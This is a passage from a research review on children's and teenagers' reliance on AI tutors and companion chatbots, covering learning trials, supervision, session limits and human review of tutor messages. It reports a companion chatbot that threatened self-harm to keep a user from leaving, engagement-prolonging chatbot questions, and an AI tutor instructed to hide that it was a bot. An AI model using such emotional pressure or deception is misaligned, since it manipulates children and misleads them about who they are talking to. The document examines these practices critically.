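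Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, apparently because they engaged more with the practice. A pupil whose problem is far too hard may feel she has to ask for the solution, so choosing suitable problems could reduce over-reliance. But because everyone had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether the students would have learned more without one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* has a similar limitation, since both of its groups had tutoring and a person checked the AI's messages.

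These trials suggest that what pupils do with a chatbot matters more than how new its model is. Pupils can benefit when a chatbot marks their own attempt, but can learn little when it makes the attempt for them. Only the trials in Turkey, England and Taipei tested children, though, and none of them followed the same pupils for years.

### Why children trust a device too much

A child who believes that an AI's answer is right, and that reading it is a way of learning, has reason to copy it, but can be wrong about both. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two texts, using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both. Three days later, pupils understood and remembered more of a text if they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than if they had used the chatbot alone. Yet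 most preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had helped them more. The study had no group that only read the texts, so using the chatbot may still have been better than reading alone.

The position paper *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason for such misjudgements. Learning often feels difficult, and students tend to mistake the effort for failure. A fluent explanation is easy to follow, so they think they have learned it. The paper also argues that students accept what a chatbot tells them partly because of its articulate, confident tone. Unlike a classmate, who usually hesitates when guessing, a chatbot can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong.

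Children are selective about whom they believe. In experiments by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005), four-year-olds preferred to learn new words from a speaker who had named familiar objects correctly. But a child can judge a speaker this way only on subjects she already knows. If a chatbot is right about her favourite dinosaurs, that is a good reason to trust it on dinosaurs but a poor reason to trust it on a medicine or a friend's motives. She is most likely to ask about things she doesn't know, where she is least able to notice a mistake.

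Research on children and generative AI fits this account. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that children trust these systems too much and that some middle-school pupils think a chatbot is always correct. *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which children overestimated what AI can do and, without guidance, struggled to spot errors in a coherent but misleading answer. Even the Turkish pupils, who were teenagers, copied from a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, though some may have known it was unreliable and not cared.

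Warning children about over-reliance may do little, because many already know the risk. Dangol and colleagues held three sessions with 37 American fifth-graders, aged 9 and 10, in the spring of 2024. One boy, whom they call Max, predicted that a child who used AI for homework would get most of it right and then fail most tests. Bastani and colleagues reported roughly that result a few months later. A girl called Ava saw both the appeal and the risk. In the first session, she imagined an AI that did her homework so that she could spend the time on hobbies. In the second, she warned that a child who used one "won't get any practice".

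Self-doubt may strengthen the attraction. Favero and colleagues describe a cycle in which students with little faith in their own ability use AI to avoid difficult work, become less confident because they haven't done it, and then use AI more. They quote one student who said, "I will never be better than AI". The cycle is plausible, but a position paper can't show how often it happens. A good tutor could break it by giving a discouraged pupil problems that she can solve herself.

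### Teenagers who try to stop

Evidence about relying too much on AI for company comes mainly from companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, role-play or romance, rather than from AI learning devices. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. The posters gave their age as 13 to 17.

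Many of these teenagers wanted to use it less and couldn't. In 60 posts they expressed frustration with their own use, and in 36 they asked how to quit. Fifteen described stopping and then going back, sometimes after deleting and reinstalling the app many times. One said they went back to it whenever they felt low. Others wrote about skipping classes, losing sleep or giving up drawing and writing. One recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week.

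The researchers compared the posts with a standard list of six signs of behavioural addiction, including needing more of an activity over time and feeling distressed without it, and found examples of all six. These examples are not diagnoses. They also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", and teenagers who chat with a character briefly and then move on to other activities have no reason to write such posts.

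*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, examined 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. It found that users who knew the AI was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief, which suggests that attachment does not depend on mistaking a chatbot for a person. Telling a child that the character isn't real may therefore be honest and necessary without making it easier for the child to stop.

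Berkane and colleagues collected 1,489 posts about AI companions from two general forums for teenagers and 139 from six forums for parents, rather than from forums for fans of a particular app. The posts covered January 2023 to July 2026.

| Topic of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| AI taking the place of contact with people | 9% | 9% |
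| Sexual or other age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Teenagers mentioned emotional support more often than dependence, though the posts from the Character.AI forum could easily have obscured this. Parents mentioned dependence nearly as often as teenagers did, perhaps because they can see a child up late with a phone. They rarely mentioned support, perhaps because they would probably not notice a child telling a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. Parents feared that a child would stop coming to them, while teenagers wrote about spending less time with friends, parents and romantic partners, and confiding in them less.

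These posters selected themselves too. Parents often write on such forums because something has gone wrong, and their posts covered children of all ages, not just teenagers. A language model sorted all the posts into topics, and its labels for posts about lost contact with people matched those of human readers only moderately well. The percentages describe what people chose to write about, so the 19% does not mean that one teenager in five depends on a companion.

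### From companions to learning devices with a persona

Some learning devices also adopt a persona with its own name, voice and manner. A talking toy may greet a child by name, remember past conversations and be available at any hour. Berkane and colleagues report that teenagers valued memory, kindness and constant availability in companions, so a toy with these features could plausibly encourage attachment. After a few minutes with the soft toy Gabbo, some children hugged it and told it they loved it. But nobody had yet observed how they would react to losing it permanently, and young children form strong attachments to silent teddy bears without harm.

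Unlike a teddy, a talking toy can lose its memory, or stop answering because its maker has closed down. Teenagers in the Character.AI posts grieved when the company deleted characters or changed how they behaved, and one was too afraid of an update to sleep. A four-year-old might be upset in a similar way by changes to a toy, and understand them less. Posts by teenagers can't show how a four-year-old would react, but they are a reason to study what happens when a toy's service ends.

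The teenagers' accounts of romance and open-ended role-play are much less relevant to a fractions tutor. The tutor in the Turkish experiment had instructions to discuss only the problem at hand, so a pupil could hardly have used it for company, even if it had had a name and a cheerful voice. Whether a device will discuss the child's life therefore matters more than whether it has a persona.

Children can also talk about their personal lives with general-purpose chatbots, the AI they use most for schoolwork. Of the posts on teenagers' forums that named a platform, 62% named Character.AI and 28% named ChatGPT. A girl who opens ChatGPT for help with an essay can tell it about a bad day in the same conversation. For her, the learning device and the companion are the same product, so the findings on companions apply more directly to her than to a child using a maths tutor or a talking toy.

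### Does reliance reduce contact, or follow from a lack of it?

AI may replace people whom children would otherwise ask for help, or children may rely heavily on AI because they had few people to ask. A survey that questions children only once can't distinguish between these explanations, even if it finds that heavy users talk less to adults. This limitation applies to a Center for Democracy and Technology survey, which found that students at schools that used AI in more ways were more likely to prefer it to a teacher when stuck.

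Children often say they turn to AI when nobody is available. In the study by Dangol and colleagues, one girl wanted an AI planner because she couldn't ask her father for help when he was busy, and another wanted an AI to play with when no one was home. In the UK, the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025) found that 50.8% of young people felt AI helped them learn or understand things when parents and teachers weren't around. Only 15.5% felt more independent when using it for reading or writing. The Trust interprets this as a sign of reliance, but children who don't feel more independent may not feel dependent on AI either.

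The Character.AI posts contain evidence both that loneliness can lead teenagers to use the service and that using it can isolate them. Loneliness was a reason for use in 24 posts, and some teenagers had created characters to stand in for a missing or unkind parent. In 18 posts, the writers used the service less once they made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things. This suggests that they had been using it because they lacked company, although cutting down may also have given some of them time to make friends. Another 24 posts described damaged relationships or growing isolation. One teenager had stopped replying to the friend who had introduced them to the app.

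The Korean writing classes provide some evidence that a device can reduce contact by itself. After the school introduced the chatbot for everyone, quiet pupils reportedly asked the teacher even fewer questions. The teacher was still in the room, so they had not started using the chatbot because the teacher was absent. But the teacher was encouraging pupils to use it, and a child using ChatGPT at home may behave differently.

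Both processes could also happen in the same child. A boy who has just moved to a new school might start talking to a chatbot because he knows nobody, then pass up chances to meet people because the chatbot is easier. After a year, his isolation would be partly a cause of his reliance and partly a result of it.

To separate the two, researchers would need to see what happens when either the device or the people change.

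| What changes | If reliance reduces contact | If lack of contact leads to reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The child gets a chatbot | The child asks people less | The child asks people about as often |
| The child loses the chatbot | The child asks people more | The child asks people about as often and gets less help |
| The child gains a mentor | Chatbot use hardly changes | Chatbot use falls |
| A close friend moves away | Chatbot use hardly changes | Chatbot use rises |

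An experiment could test the first and third rows together by randomly giving some children a chatbot, some a weekly hour with a mentor, some both and some neither. Researchers would then count how often each child asked people for help outside the mentor's hour, and how often they asked a chatbot. Many children can already use a chatbot, so the experiment would work best with a new device or with younger children. For the last row, researchers could question the same children every month and see how their chatbot use changed after a friend left or a parent started working evenings.

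Companies sometimes create the conditions for the second row themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues note that Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Researchers already following a group of users could have compared those just under 18 with those just over it, who are otherwise very similar. If the younger group then spent more time with people, that would suggest the chatbot had been displacing that contact. If they spent no more time with people and felt lonelier, the chatbot had probably been filling a gap. Some would have moved to another app or lied about their age, so the researchers would also have to check that the younger group had stopped using chatbots for open-ended chat.

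## Adult supervision and session limits

Researchers have suggested many ways to protect children from the risks of AI but have tested few of them. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found 80 links between a safeguard and a risk. In half of these links, the safeguard had only been proposed, and it had been evaluated in only 14 (18%). They found no safeguard for five of the 36 risks.

"Evaluated" meant that researchers had built the safeguard and tested it in some way, but had not necessarily checked whether it protected children. Many tests measured only technical performance. A program that correctly spotted 95% of the messages in which a child sounds too attached to a chatbot would count as evaluated, even if nobody checked whether its warnings led any child to spend more time with friends. The review found no long-term research on displaced relationships, and no study that tested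 a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it.

Saha and colleagues searched mainly conferences on how people use computers, so they may have missed some clinical research. The studies they reviewed date from 2019 or later, but some of the most useful experiments on session limits are older and concern tablets and television rather than AI learning devices.

### Watching, checking and joining in

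Supervising a child's use of AI can mean several things. An adult can stay in the same room, which is why the University of Cambridge report recommends keeping AI toys in shared family spaces. An adult can check a dashboard (an app or web page that summarises what the child did). An adult can also use the AI with the child, which is known as joint use. Only joint use guarantees the child any contact with a person, because a parent in the same room may be answering emails, and a parent can check a dashboard from work.

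In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Research Suggests Well-Designed Preschool Apps Can Encourage Family Engagement and Self-Regulation* (2018), Alexis Hiniker describes a study showing that an adult's presence may achieve little. Children aged 4 to 6 played in a laboratory with a parent, once with ordinary toys and once with their favourite tablet games. With the tablet, children more often ignored what their parent said or trailed off mid-sentence. Parents joined in less and were more likely to look bored or wander away.

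Games that demanded constant attention interrupted conversation, but when children could set the pace, as in drawing apps, they explained what was happening and invited their parent to join in. Most games also suited only one player, who hunched over the tablet and blocked the parent's view. When a game could be played from any side, children put the tablet on the floor between themselves and their parent, as they would a board game. Makers of AI learning devices could copy both features, although a talking toy would also have to cope with interruptions, which Gabbo and ELLA did badly.

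*StoryBuddy* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) tested a tool built for parent and child to use together. While they read a story on a screen, the software suggests questions about each page, such as how a character felt, and follow-ups. The parent can ask these, ignore them or let a chatbot ask them. In a separate mode, the chatbot reads the story and questions the child while the parent does something else.

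Twelve parents and their children, aged 4 to 7, tried both modes in a single session over Zoom. The joint reading lasted about 18 minutes. Even in this mode, five parents had the software read the story aloud throughout. Four parents of younger children read it themselves, more slowly and with more emotion than the synthetic voice, and three let the child read. Most parents asked only some of the suggested questions, choosing those they thought their child would understand.

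The researchers recorded which features parents used but did not measure how much parents and children talked, and no family read an ordinary book for comparison. The suggested questions may have started conversations that would not otherwise have happened. Ten parents said the tool could make things easier for them, partly because they didn't have to think up questions themselves. But one parent found that stopping for questions on every page could interrupt the natural flow of reading together.

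StoryBuddy has two modes because parents wanted both to keep the closeness of reading together and to have something to occupy a child during a work meeting. The same product can therefore support joint use or replace it, and a single session arranged by researchers can't show which mode a family would choose at home. The test of the chatbot mode was also unrealistic, because the parent stayed within the child's sight. The designers acknowledge that a child left alone with a tablet might switch to a video game.

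*eaSEL* (2025) describes a tool for parents who can't always watch with their children. After a child watches a television episode alone, a language model picks out a social or emotional lesson in it and sets a short activity, such as drawing a time when the child had to stand up to someone. The parent later sees a summary of the episode, what the child made and a suggestion for starting a conversation.

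Twenty children aged 5 to 8 each watched two episodes, one followed by an activity and one not, and then retold both stories. Emotional words made up 5.8% of the different words they used after an activity, compared with 4.0% after only watching. The effect was small, and the children had just done an activity about feelings, so the words may simply have been fresh in their minds.

The conversation starters illustrate the gap that Saha and colleagues describe. Five parents rated how likely 59 of the starters were to lead to meaningful talk, and the average was 4.6 out of 5. Parents in the study also expected the starters to help. But the researchers chose not to observe parents and children using them, because they thought that being watched would change the conversation too much. Recorders that children wear at home for several days could reduce that problem.

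The parents were most interested in their child's own drawings and recordings, and one complained that the text took too long to read. StoryBuddy's dashboard mostly shows how many questions the child answered correctly. A drawing probably gives a parent and child more to talk about than a score does, though this would need testing.

Dashboards can also damage the contact they are meant to protect. Saha and colleagues cite youth-safety professionals who warned that automated monitoring could weaken the relationships in which young people disclose problems and get guidance. If a mother learns from an app that her son has been asking a chatbot about bullying, he no longer has to tell her, and he may resent that she knows. Other studies in the review suggest that monitoring could make teenagers feel constantly watched and trust their parents less. One proposal is to ask for the child's consent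 before a chatbot passes anything on to a parent. Children accepted that some situations, such as immediate danger, should not stay private.

### The time that supervision takes

Supervising a child on a device takes up the adult time that the device was meant to save. According to the University of Washington's *Screen Time Transitions*, a summary of Hiniker's research on children aged 1 to 5, families turn on screens mainly so that parents can do something on their own, usually housework or looking after other children. Hiniker called the iPad a "last line of defense" for a parent who, for example, hadn't managed to shower all day.

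A mother who puts on a half-hour interactive story so that she can do the washing won't have time for it if she has to take part. Reading a dashboard for five minutes would leave her 25 minutes, and staying within earshot might leave her nearly all of the half hour, but she wouldn't be taking part in the story with her child in either case. Advising parents to use devices with their children is therefore most realistic for families who already have the time.

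Using a device together adds contact between parent and child only if they would otherwise have been doing separate things. A father and daughter who would have read a book together may talk less if the software asks all the questions.

Part of supervising children is helping them use the device, and they need less of this help as they learn. Hiniker, Lee and colleagues, in *Plan & Play* (2017), tested an app that lets young children plan their time on a phone or tablet. Parents offered help 96 times while 11 children made their first plans, or about nine times per child. When the children later made a second plan with a researcher, they used the controls correctly without help in 53 of 60 instances.

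But the help was also a form of contact. One mother asked her daughter which game she wanted more time on, then showed her how to change the time by dragging a slider. When a child no longer needs help, the parent saves time, but the two also have one less reason to talk.

In schools and services, one adult may have to supervise many children. Saha and colleagues describe dashboards with alerts that staff had a new duty to respond to, although there were too few staff to do it. A school that buys such a system to save staff time might have to hire someone to monitor it or leave alerts unanswered.

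### How young children react when a session ends

Session limits should take less of a parent's time than joint use if children accept them. The University of Washington's *Two-minute warnings make kids' screen time tantrums worse* (2016) suggests they usually do. Hiniker and her colleagues interviewed 27 families with young children, then had 28 others keep diaries of screen use for two weeks. The children were aged 1 to 5, and the screens included televisions, phones and tablets. Parents recorded children's reactions to the end of screen time as neutral in 59% of cases, positive in 19% and negative in 22%.

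| What ended screen time | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| A change of situation, such as leaving for school or a friend coming to play | 39% |
| The child lost interest | 25% |
| The parent decided | 15% |
| The game or video reached a natural stopping point | 11% |
| A rule agreed beforehand | 9% |

A quarter of the sessions ended because the child lost interest, although parents thought children rarely did so by themselves. A parent's decision or an agreed rule ended about another quarter. Many sessions therefore end without a timer built into the device.

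Children who got a two-minute warning from a parent were more upset, although the researchers had expected the warning to help them stop. Parents may have given warnings mainly when they expected trouble. The result held up when the researchers tried to allow for this, but the study can't completely rule it out because parents chose when to give a warning.

Children stopped more easily when stopping was part of a routine, when they reached a natural stopping point or when the technology seemed to be the reason they had to stop. One couple had let their child watch a show on holiday and then faced tantrums when they refused it at home. The tantrums ended when they told him the show wasn't available in Seattle.

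Julie Kientz, the study's senior author, said that children of this age often get into power struggles, and that they can do so much more easily with a person than with technology. The researchers therefore suggested that an app might give the warning instead. Hiniker's thesis, *Supporting Intentional Media Use in Families*, also concludes that young children find it easier to stop when the technology encourages them to than when parents do so without its support. A limit built into a talking toy might therefore spare parents an argument as well as some work.

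Plan & Play was designed to involve children in setting the limit. A cartoon panda asks the child to choose a total time, pick some apps, put them in order and divide the time between them. The parent and child then each press a button to agree. When an app's time is up, a message appears, but the child can dismiss it and keep playing.

Eleven children aged 4 to 6 made plans for 15 minutes of play, with a parent beside them. The children made 31 of the 41 planned changes immediately and five more after a short delay. In three cases, the child ignored the message until the parent stepped in. In the other two, the parent moved the child on before the child could respond. Hiniker and colleagues reported that children made the change without intervention 93% of the time, but that figure seems to count those two cases as successes. If they are counted as interventions, the figure is 88% (36 of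 41).

Most of these changes were probably also easier than putting the tablet away. There was one plan per child, so only about 11 of the 41 changes can have ended play. In the rest, the child moved from one chosen game to another. The study shows that children as young as four can follow a short plan with a parent's help, but it doesn't show that planning will get an unsupervised child off a tablet at home.

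Hiniker's 2018 article also describes an experiment in which children used a tablet app to make a playlist of YouTube videos. When the playlist finished, the app reminded them of the activity they had planned to do next, but one version also began playing more videos automatically. Without autoplay, children regularly put the tablet away themselves, even though they knew they could watch more, and often told their parents that they were done and what they were going to do next. With autoplay, they stayed to watch, were less likely to talk about their next activity and more often needed a parent to intervene.

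This experiment is the most relevant to displacement because the way the session ended affected what children said to their parents. An announcement such as "I'm done" is brief, but it gives the parent an opening to reply. Meevee's *Can giving children more control reduce screen-time battles?*, a company blog post about the research, adds that locking children out at the end worked no better than letting the playlist finish. If that second-hand account is right, a clear ending may matter more for young children than a lock.

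### When there is no natural end

A language model can keep a conversation going indefinitely, unlike a playlist, which ends after its last video. Gabbo's answer to the child who said "I'm sad" ended, "Let's keep the fun going. What shall we talk about next?" Ending with a question works rather like autoplay, because it gives a child who was about to wander off something to answer.

Some designs keep people using a product longer than they would like. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), which is not about children, proposes the term "attention capture dark patterns" for designs that manipulate users into spending time and attention against their interests. One example is a game that makes players return at particular times. In the 2016 diary study, parents blamed autoplay and suggested videos for many of their conflicts over screens. Hiniker argues that many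 commercial apps for preschoolers hijack children's attention and interrupt their interactions with other people.

Chatbots can also pressure users through what they say. Saha and colleagues describe a companion chatbot that threatened to harm itself when a user tried to leave. They call this a "relational" nudge because the pressure comes from a simulated relationship rather than a button or notification. An adaptive practice program that only sets fractions problems can't do this, but a talking toy could do it more mildly by saying that it will be lonely, and a four-year-old might well believe it.

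A timer would eventually stop such a conversation but would not make it easier for the child to leave sooner. Designers could instead give the toy natural endings, such as finishing a story and saying goodbye, or asking no new questions after ten minutes, so that the child would have to choose to continue. The autoplay experiment suggests this might work, but it tested videos, and children may find it harder to walk away from a toy that talks to them.

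### What a time limit counts

According to a 2020 article in Zero to Three, a journal on early childhood, concepts such as "screen time" have lost relevance. Parents once decided which television programmes to allow, but now they also have to consider apps, games, video platforms, virtual assistants and connected toys.

Minutes of use are a poor measure of displacement, so a daily limit could even reduce contact, for example by ending a session in which a girl and her grandfather are thinking up questions for a chatbot together. But a fixed limit is easy to remember, and parents can apply it without investigating every new product.

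On the American Academy of Pediatrics' website for parents, *Screen time and temper tantrums* suggests working out agreements that all family members can follow, to prevent conflict. It advises parents to start from what young children already know about balance, such as that they can't have ice cream at every meal. Parents can then explain that families also need time for work, school and conversation. This partly resembles Plan & Play, in which the child helps set the limit and knows about it beforehand. Unlike a daily total, an agreement can also cover where and with whom a child uses a device.

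### Whether children go back to people

No study appears to have shown that limiting a child's use of an AI device increases the child's contact with people. If a limit cuts a boy's chatbot use from 50 minutes a day to 20, he might spend the other 30 minutes playing with his brother, reading alone or watching YouTube. Researchers couldn't tell which from the chatbot's log, so they would need a record of his whole day.

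The diary study suggests that having someone to play with might help. Screen time most often ended because the child's situation changed, for example when a friend knocked on the door to play. A limit alone frees time in the child's day, but the child still has to find someone to play with.

The Digital Wellness Lab advises parents to know what they will ask the child to do, and what they will do themselves, after screen time ends. Hiniker's group imagined an app that, two minutes before a session ends, would tell a child it was almost time to eat lunch or meet a friend. In 2018, University of Washington researchers recommended that designers give parents a specific role in children's apps. A storytelling toy could combine these ideas by suggesting, at the end of a session, that the child tell the story to someone else.

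But somebody has to be free to listen. If the toy sends a girl to her father while he is cooking, he has to stop or find her something else to do, which could easily be another screen. It would be better to set the session to end when supper is ready. This also fits the 2016 finding about routines. A child who argues for more screen time after a Friday night treat may be happy to turn off the television when breakfast is on the table.

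Teenagers are harder to limit because they have more alternatives. Saha and colleagues warn that abrupt restrictions on companion chatbots may push users to other systems. A teenager locked out of one chatbot can open another within a minute, perhaps one with weaker protections. A lock also does nothing about the loneliness that leads some teenagers to use companions. Switching is less of a concern with adaptive practice programs, since few pupils will look for another source of practice problems.

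The review describes gentler designs for companion chatbots, including prompts to reflect on their use, natural stopping points in conversations and encouragement to reconnect with people offline. Some laws already require companion chatbots to remind users to take breaks. But none of the studies in the review tested the gentler designs for long enough to show whether they reduce attachment or dependence.

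Encouragement to talk to people may also be too vague for the teenagers who need it most. A chatbot can tell a girl to talk to a friend about a quarrel, but that helps little if the quarrel was with her only friend. It might help more if she had already named someone, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for the chatbot to suggest. Researchers could compare this design with a strict time limit in a randomised trial, as long as they also checked whether teenagers had moved to another chatbot.

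## Human review, and the rules that ask for it

A session limit changes how long a child talks with a device, but not what the device tells the child. In human review, a person checks what an AI says to a child, or what it decides about the child, before or after it takes effect. Review also seems to put an adult back into the exchange, so a school might offer it as an answer to displacement as well as to bad advice. Its effect on displacement depends on what the adult does and whether the child can reach them.

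### Where the person stands

Stanford's SCALE Initiative arranges tutoring by what it calls relational intensity, the depth and consistency of the human connection between pupil and tutor.

| Tutoring model | Who talks with the pupil | Who helps or checks | SCALE's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | A person | No AI during the session | Robust; highly effective |
| Human tutoring with AI support | A person | AI advises the tutor | Emerging; may match or beat human tutoring alone |
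| AI tutoring with human support | AI | A person oversees and steps in | Emerging; depends on how schools use it |
| AI-only tutoring | AI | Nobody | Emerging; effectiveness unknown |

Chris Agnew, who directs SCALE's AI research hub, told Education Week (2026) that people who hear "AI tutor" usually imagine a young person alone with a chatbot. That describes only the bottom row. A tutor who receives suggestions from an AI belongs in the second row, and one who approves each of the AI's messages belongs in the third. SCALE has no separate row for a teacher who reads the logs the next day. That arrangement is closest to the bottom row because the pupil is alone with the AI at the time, although the teacher may later raise something with the pupil.

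The third row covers very different jobs. In one, adults encouraged American pupils who were using an AI reading tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this encouragement raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve reading. The adults sat with the children but were not there to check the AI. In the UK trial by Google and Eedi, a person checked every message but never met the pupils.

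### Approving every message

In that trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 91 of the 165 pupils got only a pre-written hint when they answered a question wrongly, and the other 74 got a typed chat. For each chat, software randomly assigned either a human tutor to write the messages or Google's model LearnLM to draft them for a tutor to check. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had to edit each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves.

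*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no edits or with a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. The most common reason for edits was pace, which accounted for 44.3% of them. LearnLM tended to keep asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and tutors overrode it when they saw a pupil losing patience. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone. Tutors seldom stepped in because the maths was wrong. They were mostly doing what Megan Ennion found teachers do better than AI, which is noticing frustration and adjusting to it.

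| Outcome | Hint only | Human tutor | Reviewed AI | Reviewed AI minus human tutor, in points (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

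All three intervals include zero, so the reviewed AI may have been no better than a tutor working alone. The researchers put the probability that it was better on the next unit at 93.6%, which may be too high. The 704 chats compared came from at most 74 pupils, and although the analysis adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance, it doesn't appear to allow for the same pupil being counted many times. Both kinds of chat were clearly better than a hint at helping pupils correct the immediate mistake.

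A larger trial followed in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools, divided between standard materials, a human tutor and two versions of the AI tutor, one of which has more information about the pupil. A person again reviews every AI message. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is an independent maths test. This design fixes two weaknesses of the first trial, which switched pupils between tutors and measured success only on Eedi's own questions. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but appears to have published none by early December.

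Neither trial included a group that received unchecked AI messages. There are good reasons not to try that on children first, but without such a group the trials cannot isolate the effect of human review. LearnLM's drafts might have taught just as well unedited, in which case the tutors added only safety. But the tutors may have been essential if, without their edits, pupils would have given up after the fourth question about an answer they had already got right.

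Eedi's platform is moving towards lighter review. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial in 28 UK schools for the school year that began in September 2026. The AI opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone approving individual messages. Pupils who ask for help will get more direct contact with a person than they did through approved messages. But the quiet pupils in the Korean writing classes rarely asked their teacher for anything, and pupils like them may never ask for a tutor.

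### Advising the tutor

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested a system in which only the tutor sees the AI's suggestions. In spring 2024 they randomly gave some of 783 online tutors a button to press when a pupil was stuck. It produced three possible replies, each based on a different teaching strategy, and the tutor could edit them, swap them for others or ignore them. More than 1,000 pupils from a school district in the southern United States took part, in typed maths sessions during the school day. They were in grades 3 to 8, although SCALE has described them as elementary pupils.

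When tutors had the tool, pupils passed the short test at the end of the session 66% of the time, compared with 62% otherwise, a gain of four percentage points (95% confidence interval about one to seven). With the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, at least matching that of the best-rated tutors without the tool. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) found no significant gain in end-of-year maths scores, possibly because the trial lasted only two months.

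Using the tool in a session had an estimated effect of 14 points, three and a half times the effect of having access to it, which implies that tutors used it in only about three sessions out of ten. Tutors with access asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise than tutors without it.

Pupils also rated how much their tutor cared about how well they did. The average was 4.3 out of 5 whether or not the tutor had the tool. Using the tool's wording apparently did not make tutors seem less caring, although pupils changed tutors often and so had little chance to form a view of any of them.

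Tutor CoPilot seems unlikely to displace human contact, because the pupil still talks with a person who decides what to say. The tool could affect tutors' pay, since a company might hire less experienced tutors and rely on the software to compensate, but pupils would still have contact with a person.

### Does a reviewer the child never meets count as contact?

Pupils on Eedi see the same screen, with typed messages from a stranger, whether they are chatting with a human tutor or with the reviewed AI. If typing with an unseen teacher counts as human contact, then a message that the same teacher has read, judged and chosen to send is arguably some human contact too. The teacher follows the whole conversation, and can tell when a child is upset and write something different. Pupils with the reviewed AI also did no worse on any learning outcome the trial measured.

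But contact normally goes both ways. The reviewer learns something about the child, while the child learns nothing about the reviewer and can't look for them next week. One tutor said she liked to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. She could add the greeting herself, but it would be one line in a conversation that LearnLM had mostly written.

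A typical reviewed chat had eight AI messages, and tutors changed about a quarter of all drafts, so a pupil received roughly two messages per chat that a tutor had altered, some only by an emoji. Researchers who measure displacement could count these separately from the six or so that a tutor approved unchanged. Separate counts would show the change in who is talking to the child while still recording human help, such as when a teacher stepped in because a boy was about to give up.

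Pupils knew when they agreed to take part in the trial that their tutors might use AI support. But the instructions to LearnLM gave it a tutor's name and told it not to let pupils know it was a bot. A sample reply for rude pupils reminded them that they were speaking to "a real person". That was not quite false while a teacher approved each message, but it would become false as soon as the review stopped, and pupils would have no way of noticing. A child who thinks a tutor called Claire is helping her may feel accompanied, but she can't decide to ask a person instead, because she thinks she already has.

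On balance, approved messages seem more like supervision than company. Their effect on a child's contact with people depends on what the child would have had otherwise. A pupil who would have had a pre-written hint gains a little of a teacher's attention, while one who would have had a tutor to herself loses most of what that tutor would have said in their own words.

### How many children one reviewer can serve

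The time needed to review messages limits how widely reviewed AI can be used. If each child's chat produces a message every *g* seconds and a tutor needs *r* seconds to check one, the tutor can serve at most *g* ÷ *r* children at once.

After the 2025 trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played pupils. New chats began every minute until the working tutor could no longer cope.

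| | Tutor alone | Tutor reviewing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a chat (minutes) | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Chats finished per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Tutor's time per chat (minutes) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Cost per chat | £1.00 | £0.86 |

Each pupil's chat had eight messages in 5.1 minutes, or about one every 38 seconds. A tutor with 3.5 chats open therefore had about 11 seconds per message to read the pupil's last reply, check the maths and make any changes. With ten pupils at once, the tutor would have under four seconds per message, and with a class of thirty, just over one second, which isn't enough to read most messages.

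Full review therefore saves little of the tutor time that makes AI tutoring attractive. Tutors had about 50% more chats open at once, but finished only 16% more an hour because the reviewed chats lasted longer. The time a tutor spent on each chat fell by only about 14 seconds. Tutors still did most of the work, but spent their time checking rather than talking. These figures come from a simulation in which colleagues pretended to be teenagers, so real figures could differ considerably.

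SCALE recommends about 90 minutes of tutoring a week. At that rate, a tutor who reviewed 3.5 chats at once for 30 hours a week could look after 70 pupils, compared with 46 without the AI. England's plan to offer AI tutoring to 450,000 pupils would then need about 6,400 full-time reviewers.

Bibi Groot of Eedi told the US news outlet KRDO that the company has about 25 tutors and would need "an army" to reach pupils more widely. She suggested having AI respond first, with people stepping in when a conversation goes off course or a misunderstanding persists. If a tutor checked only one message in ten, the same 11 seconds would be enough to cover 35 pupils. But if software chooses which messages to check, a child's access to a person depends on the software detecting that she needs one.

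### Approving by habit

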